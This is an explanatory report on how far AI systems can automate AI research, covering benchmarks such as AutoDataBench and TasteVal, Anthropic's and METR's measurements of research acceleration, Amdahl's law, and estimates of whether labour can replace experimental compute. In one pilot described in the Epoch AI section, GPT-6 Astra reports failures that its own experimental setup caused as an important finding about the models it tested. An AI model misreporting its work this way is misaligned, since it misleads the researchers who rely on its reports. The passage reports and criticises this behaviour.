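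Expert data takes time as well as money. Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, and a supplier recruits chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, then wait while the developer tests how it affects the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different, so the supplier has to change the instructions or find other chemists. If each new generation of models needed several such rounds, the rounds would set a minimum time between generations, much like the three extra months in the earlier example. Faster AI research would shorten the developer's part of each round but not the chemists' part.

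AI systems already do some of the experts' work, although suppliers forbid contractors to use them because customers are paying for human knowledge. When one retail expert's time limit fell from eight hours a task to three and a half, she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her write requests that the two chatbots could not answer. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Some of the expert data that developers buy is therefore partly synthetic, and the buyers may not know how much.

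### AI agents as task writers

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an open test of whether AI agents can do this kind of work. In each trial, an agent receives a task from a public benchmark and records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the "target model" that the new data is supposed to improve. The agent has 45 minutes to write one new task, including a working environment and a program that checks the result, and may try out drafts on the target model. The study used 24 original tasks from software engineering, scientific computing and office work, and each agent wrote two new tasks for each original.

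The score multiplies three terms:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the new task has any of eight serious defects and 1 otherwise. For example, the checking program might never test whether the answer is right, or the task might be the original with different names and numbers. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. This range is fairly wide, since a task that the model solves half the time has an 87.5 per cent chance of falling within it.

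Quality measures whether the new task exposes the same weaknesses as the original. Before the trial, another model, Claude Opus 5, reads the target model's attempts and lists the decisions that caused trouble. One was to settle a conflict between two sources by their dates, without checking whether one explicitly replaced the other. The agent never sees this list. If it contains N decisions that can be scored, then

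quality = min(1, decisions covered / (0.6 × N, rounded up))

If the list has five decisions, a task that covers three earns full marks. Luo and colleagues did not require all five because, in an early run, every task that covered the whole list was a copy of the original.

In one of the original tasks, the target model had to find a customer's complaint in an inbox and post a summary for the support team. It succeeded every time, so the task was useless for training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned this into a task in which an engineer starting a morning shift has to read the night's alerts and list the critical incidents that are still open, ignoring any that a later email reports as resolved. The target model succeeded in two of six attempts.

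Such successes were rare. The table shows the results for all five agents, and for a second run in which Kimi K3 had four times as much time. A task is usable if it has the right difficulty and no serious defect.

| Agent | Tasks of the right difficulty | Usable tasks out of 48 | Score (maximum 1) | Hours per usable task | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 9 | 0.184 | 4.1 | $11.88 |
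| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 10 | 0.177 | 3.4 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 14.6% | 7 | 0.139 | 4.7 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 9 | 0.130 | 4.3 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 5 | 0.097 | 6.8 | $4.81 |
| Kimi K3, 180 minutes | about 60% | 29 | 0.541 | 3.8 | $12.62 |

Most tasks failed because they were too easy or too hard. The agents usually understood the target model's weaknesses, and their usable tasks met at least 70 per cent of the requirements for full marks on quality. But they tended to test a draft once, make a large change and submit the result without retesting it. Sometimes an agent added a trap and then explained it in the instructions to make the task fair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hit the right difficulty most often, but mainly by staying too close to the original, and seven of its twelve tasks at that difficulty had a serious defect.

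Kimi K3's score nearly tripled when it had 180 minutes, and it improved in all three fields. Luo and colleagues also set it to maximum reasoning effort for that run, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from the extra time. They treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. They did not test OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can write tasks of the required quality, but not efficiently. The agents still look cheap compared with human experts. At Mercor's advertised average of $86 an hour, a task that takes between three and a half and eight hours costs $300 to $690. The most expensive agent produced a usable task for $28, in about as many hours as a person would need. A developer can also run thousands of agents at once. The comparison is rough, because the human tasks were different in kind and the agents' costs exclude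 running the target model and the judge. Luo and colleagues also report no score for human experts on the same job. But the gap is more than tenfold, and a developer can tolerate a high failure rate if it can discard the failures automatically.

Luo and colleagues did not train a model on the surviving tasks, so it is still unknown whether those tasks would make good training data. Their judge could also have missed defects that would matter in training. The agents also had a lot of help, because they started from finished tasks in fields where a program can check the result, and they did not have to decide what makes a task good. An agent that replaced Mercor's lawyers would have to write the criteria for good legal advice itself.

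## Anthropic's measurements of AI doing AI research

The leading developers also still rely on their staff to decide what counts as good AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how much of the remaining work Claude does. Favaro and Clark divide building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding what to try and interpreting the results. They conclude that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

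### Eight times as much code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They still decided what to build, directed Claude and reviewed the results.

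These two figures are hard to reconcile. A fifth of eight is 1.6, so the code that Anthropic did not credit to Claude could alone exceed everything its engineers used to write, yet one employee reported not having written any code for five months. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work, and that the uncredited code includes files that other software generated automatically. Lines of code are also a crude measure, and Favaro and Clark say that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

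Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for research as a whole. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and their code output rises by a factor M while AI does nothing for the rest of their work. In a standard economic model, their total output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

If β is one half, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. This estimate barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. But AI systems may use more lines to do the same thing, and people now ask for code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program at METR that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's final estimate is a factor of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

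Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would probably never have had someone spend four years on these fixes, so the estimate doesn't measure how much time the company saved.

Claude has also become better at problems without a clear specification. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. Its success rate in sessions on the most open-ended problems rose from 26 to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. Another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and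 changes in the kind of work people gave Claude could explain some of the rise.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have pursued anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without any AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

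Today's models are far better than the ones in that experiment, but the fourfold estimate still looks high compared with other surveys. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that the value of their work in March 2026 was about twice what it would have been without AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates. The questions in the two surveys differed, and four times as much output may be worth only twice as much if the extra work is less important. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing. The accuracy of the fourfold estimate matters beyond Anthropic because Cunningham and colleagues convert it into a condition for self-sustaining growth.

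### Experiments with a goal that people set

Anthropic gives every new model the same speed test. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model, and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. People supply the program, the goal and the checks, and the model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

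The size of the speed-up depends mostly on how inefficient the original program was, so a 52-fold speed-up doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. Favaro and Clark advise readers to compare the models with each other and with the human researcher instead.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, gives an idea of what is possible with code that people have already tuned. According to VentureBeat, an AI agent changes a training program, trains a small language model for about five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text. The agent keeps the change if the predictions improve, and otherwise restores the previous version and tries something else. According to VibeCodeHQ, a person writes instructions on what the agent should try and which limits it must respect, but never edits the training code.

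Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a somewhat larger model 11 per cent faster. Only 3 per cent of the experiments led to an improvement, which is tolerable when each takes a few minutes of computing and no human attention. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes a session of ten and a half hours that improved the prediction score by 2.8 per cent. The biggest gain came from halving the amount of text the model processed between adjustments. The agent also found that skilled researchers had never applied regularisation to one part of the network. Regularisation is a standard way to limit how closely a model fits its training text.

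An 11 per cent saving is small compared with a 52-fold speed-up, but still useful. If an agent could find similar savings on a frontier model every two days, AI development would already look very different. But the easiest improvements run out, and techniques that help a small model often fail on a large one.

In another Anthropic project, agents designed the experiments as well as running them. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method by

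share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, recovered 97 per cent. If the weak supervisor scored 60 per cent and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80, the humans' result would be equivalent to a score of 64.6 per cent and the agents' to 79.4.

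The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people would work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of compute. The extra time is a realistic advantage, because a company can start more agents far more easily than it can hire more researchers, but the result doesn't show that the agents were better hour for hour. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the score overstated how useful their discovery was.

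### Choosing the next step

Favaro and Clark also report a test of research taste. They reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as a model's unexpectedly low score, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

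Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. These results are much less impressive than they sound, because the comparisons were selected from moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If these two sets of moments represented all of a researcher's decisions, more than two thirds of those decisions would have to be poor for Mythos Preview to choose better overall. Such a high share is unlikely at a leading AI company.

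Nobody tried the suggestions, so it is uncertain how many would have worked. The improvement between models is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. But with 129 moments, chance alone could move each percentage by about eight points in either direction. The people in these sessions had chosen the problem and done all the work leading up to the decision.

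Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested models' choices by running the experiments they chose. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as choosing data for pretraining or making a model resist hostile prompts. In an example task that was published but not used, the model must pick the best 500 million tokens for training a small model from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent writes the code and runs it, and the model reads the results and decides what to do next. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

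Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same budget, and only the best attempt counted. The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours

where both figures are the hours needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

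GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

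These two trends can both hold because research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and needs 20 more to reach 100. A model that reaches 100 after 20 hours and finishes at 103 has a compute multiplier of 2, though its final result is only 3 per cent better. The multiplier is more useful to a company short of chips, since saving half the chip time lets it run a second project. The final result matters more if the company needs a better answer than people can find.

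The models still had clear weaknesses as researchers. The best experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

The models also invented nothing new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The best submissions mostly combined known methods. But by the same classification, the human experts invented nothing new either, so the result may reflect the limits of working with one chip for 40 hours more than a difference between people and models.

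### Epoch AI's test on its own work

TasteVal suggests that AI has overtaken expert researchers at designing experiments, but Epoch AI got much less favourable results when it tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that included planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch AI expects of its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because an employee would have to revise such work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

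Results from a second round came out in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

The two tests differ most in the feedback they give. A model in TasteVal can try an idea, get a reliable score within minutes and try something else, so it can recover from a bad guess. Epoch AI's models had to judge for themselves whether a chart was clear or a research plan was worth carrying out. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by hiding the score on four of their tasks. This seems to have roughly halved the models' efficiency, with Opus 5.0's compute multiplier falling from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage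 because the human experts had been able to see their scores.

The standards also differ. TasteVal measures how quickly a model can match an expert's score on a single metric, while Epoch AI asks whether somebody could use the work as it stands, and one serious mistake can make it unusable however good the rest is. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a similar weakness, and in both cases the model did not check whether the experiment itself might have caused the result.

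The tests agree more than their headlines suggest. AI systems can improve a given number very efficiently, but they are worse at deciding whether the number is meaningful. A developer can already hand over the work of improving the number, but if AI also made that judgment, a person would currently have to check everything. Epoch AI found that such checking was needed for all but one of its original tasks. The exception was basic chart-making, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and its staff now use AI for it.

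### Lambert's objection and Amdahl's law

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that this remaining human work will prevent a rapid takeoff. He agrees that AI models have become central to AI development and expects rapid progress for a year or more. But he thinks friction will weaken each round of self-improvement, and that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

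One source of friction is that programs like autoresearch improve a single number, while a good model has to do well on many things at once. Lambert says over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Another is that thousands of copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. The models also need people to direct them. Lambert thinks a researcher could plausibly use three or four agents well, but few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, full-scale experiments cost so much that people will keep arguing over who gets the chips, however capable the models are.

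Lambert illustrates the problem of parallel agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of some work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 90 per cent of AI research ten times faster, research overall becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, times faster. The 10 per cent that people still do at the old speed then takes more than half of the total time. Even if AI did its 90 per cent instantly, research overall would be only ten times faster.

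| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI's share 10 times faster | AI's share 100 times faster | AI's share instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Favaro and Clark write that human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code, and that employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI's records show a similar dependence on people. By mid-August 2026, the agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and only a minimal share of the agents' output was high-level planning.

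Amdahl's law supports Lambert less than it appears to, though. It limits how many times faster research can become, but if progress was exponential before, it will still be exponential at five times the speed. Lambert's straight line would require something else, such as problems getting harder as fast as the researchers speed up. The law also treats p as fixed, but developers are trying to raise it, and going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to ease its review bottleneck, and a retrospective test suggested that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures on its website.

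The growth in code is some evidence against a rigid bottleneck. Kwa points out that if researchers spent half their time on code and could not use more of it without doing more of everything else, even perfect automation could only double the code they produced. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. Either the extra code is partly substituting for other work, or a good deal of it has little value, and line counts are not enough to tell which.

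Progress across the whole company is therefore a better test than progress in any one part of the work. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

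Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's estimate leads to nearly the same number. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which the speed-up of research equals the speed-up of labour raised to the power of 0.55, because experiments also need compute. Under this rule, a labour speed-up of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast. The agreement could be a coincidence, since both estimates are very uncertain and use different comparison periods.

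A speed-up of 1.7 is below the lowest ceiling in the table, so we can't infer the real ceiling from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This counts against Lambert's expectation that the losses would appear quickly. But a single year of data fits both lasting acceleration and the start of an S-curve, and most of the benchmarks use tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to automate. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

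The speed-up also came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

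### Whether research taste can be learned

Favaro and Clark anticipate the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research. They reply that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that ideas like the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the sort of work Claude does well. They argue that even if Claude never becomes good at choosing problems, people could spend nearly all their time setting directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person would direct far more research than before.

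TasteVal fits this picture of research, since combining known methods was enough to beat the experts. But Favaro and Clark go too far in saying that a Claude without taste would still bring "compounding acceleration". If people kept 5 per cent of the work and did it no faster, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 20 times. That would transform the industry, but research would stop accelerating as it approached the cap, unless people's share of the work kept shrinking. Their share might even grow. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress could slow if modest improvements become scarce and further gains depend on new ideas.

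Anthropic's other reply is that taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Models already seem to be acquiring it in designing experiments. They are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments. On four of the TasteVal tasks, they have closed half of the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction, and at the present rate they would close 90 per cent of it by late 2030. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result need not run it, which would ease the limits that Whitfill and Wu study.

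There is less evidence that models can choose which ideas deserve an experiment. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose, rank and forecast small follow-up experiments. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments. Three AI judges found 194 sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first experiment each model had written down.

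The companies expect to solve this soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that Clark sees a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of that year. But Favaro and Clark allow that more compute and data may not give a model the judgement of a great researcher, in which case developers would need a new idea. This judgement may also be harder to train than other skills. A model that designs an experiment can learn from the result within hours, but it can take years to find out whether a research problem was worth choosing, and each researcher makes only a few such choices for a model to learn from.

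## Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the need for experimental compute

Even researchers with excellent taste have to test their ideas about AI, which usually means training an AI model. AI systems might supply unlimited research labour, but their experiments would have to share a limited number of chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises this as a problem for simple models of a software intelligence explosion. If experiments keep needing as much compute, models in which research labour alone drives progress overstate the chance of an explosion. People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers can learn the same things from fewer or smaller experiments.

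The dispute is about how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from what AI companies had bought, and got two opposite answers.

### Unlimited researchers, fixed chips

Both sides of the debate use the same equation, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L are each set to 1 at their present levels. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

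If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1 (and ρ is therefore negative), they are complements, and the scarce input limits the total amount of research.

Tom Davidson works through the consequences in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving labour and compute equal weights of one half. Keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so

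highest possible Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

Unlimited labour can make progress at most 0.5^(−5), or 32, times as fast if ρ is −0.2, and at most twice as fast if ρ is −1. The table shows how quickly progress approaches these limits.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
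| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ρ at −1, the equation is the same as Amdahl's law for a case where AI speeds up half of the work.

These ceilings limit the speed of progress, so software would keep improving after reaching one. But good ideas get harder to find, so a developer that had already made the best possible use of its chips would need more experiments for each new improvement, and progress would slow down. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

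Evidence from Anthropic already counts somewhat against the lowest row. If ρ were −1, the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR tentatively attributed to AI there would require nearly six times as much labour. That is more than twice Kwa's estimate of how much AI has multiplied labour. However, METR's and Kwa's estimates are both very uncertain, and the equal weights are assumed only for convenience.

### What four companies bought

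Between 2014 and 2024 computing became far cheaper relative to researchers. Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, then

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of a line through the data therefore gives σ. They had 27 data points, each for one company in one year.

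Most of the data involved guesswork. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Some wages come from financial statements, but others are from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was always one third of the compute used to train a company's models, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the equation in two versions. The first uses compute as the input. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. Their reasoning is that useful experiments have to get larger as models do.

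Depending on this choice, the same purchases can give very different values of σ, as an invented example shows. Suppose chips become 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company comes to use 100 times as much research compute per researcher. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2. But suppose the company's training runs also become 1,000 times larger. Each researcher can then run only a tenth as many frontier-sized experiments, and each experiment costs 100 times more relative to wages. Use has fallen tenfold in response to a hundredfold rise in price, so σ is 0.5.

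The real data behaved in much the same way:

| Data | σ, with compute as the input | σ, with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that labour easily replaces compute. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave qualitatively similar results. This overstates the similarity in the last row, where the first version's elasticity falls below 1 and the inputs become weak complements. Still, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would cap progress at about 300 times the present pace,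 a limit that would hardly matter for a long time.

Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that in the second, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, because they set research compute at a third of training compute. All the variation comes from headcounts and prices. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the second version fits so well.

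Later evidence suggests that the ratio of one third was much too low. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and listed another $1 billion for research compute, but Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know how the company distinguishes the two. Epoch AI instead estimated the total cost of the final runs behind OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for three to five and a half months. The final runs came to about $500 million of a research and development total of $5 billion, so everything else cost about nine times as much.

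Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest paid for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Chips also probably sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

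If the true ratio was nine in every year, the mistake would change only the constant in the equation and neither estimate of σ. But if the ratio changed as the companies grew, both estimates could be wrong. As with expert data, heavy spending on experiments doesn't show that they are indispensable.

Forecasters have mostly had to make an assumption about the role of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that compute is a bottleneck, but leaves a full account of its role to future research.

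### Improvements that need large models

A shortage of chips could hold back software progress even if experiments needed no compute, because some innovations improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the innovations made training only about 8 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested still gave less than a hundredfold gain.

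Much of the missing gain seems to come from changes whose value grows with scale. The most important was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early kind of Transformer. The other large change was adopting the compute-optimal ratio of text to parameters. Together the two changes account for a factor of about 1,300, and everything else in the reconstruction contributes a factor of only 2.6.

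If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale, and would have stopped if training runs had stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only with enough training compute to exploit it. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms, but the developer would gain little until it had more chips, so the growth of the chip supply would limit the rate of progress.

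Final training runs take only about a tenth of a developer's research and development compute, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips could make one run up to ten times larger in the same time by devoting all of that compute to it. It could make this increase only once, though, and would have no compute left for experiments.

Small experiments may also fail to identify the best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention could look unremarkable, or even harmful, until somebody tries it on a large model. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that training on human feedback would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. He also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on innovations with the opposite problem, which "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace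 of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one.

Ho takes the evidence for scale-dependent progress seriously but doesn't think it is conclusive. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend by a factor of about 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and Ho suspects that better data explains a large part of software progress. Models had improved considerably in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than larger scale does. If data is the main source of progress, AI systems might keep improving models on the same chips by building better reinforcement learning environments.

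### Davidson's replies

The sceptics' numbers come largely from other industries. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ceiling of about six times the present pace. Davidson objects in Forethought's research note that AI researchers can run smaller experiments, while a washing-machine factory has no equivalent option. Such estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because companies find new ways to use whatever has become plentiful, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in this way within weeks.

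The estimates also count workers without accounting for their skill. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Whitfill and Wu avoid the comparison with factories, but they also treat all researchers as equally skilled, so their study doesn't answer this objection.

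The TasteVal results support Davidson, since a model that needs less than half the chip time to match an expert is replacing compute with better judgement. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the probability that improving research taste could set off runaway progress by itself rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this use of the trend naive, because it assumes that the trend continues and carries over to frontier research. TasteVal's small tasks are also a poor test of whether judgement can replace very large experiments.

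Davidson's most important reply is that compute is the wrong input to hold fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't make more of these possible because developers use the savings to train more capable models. Whitfill and Wu's second version is based on this reasoning.

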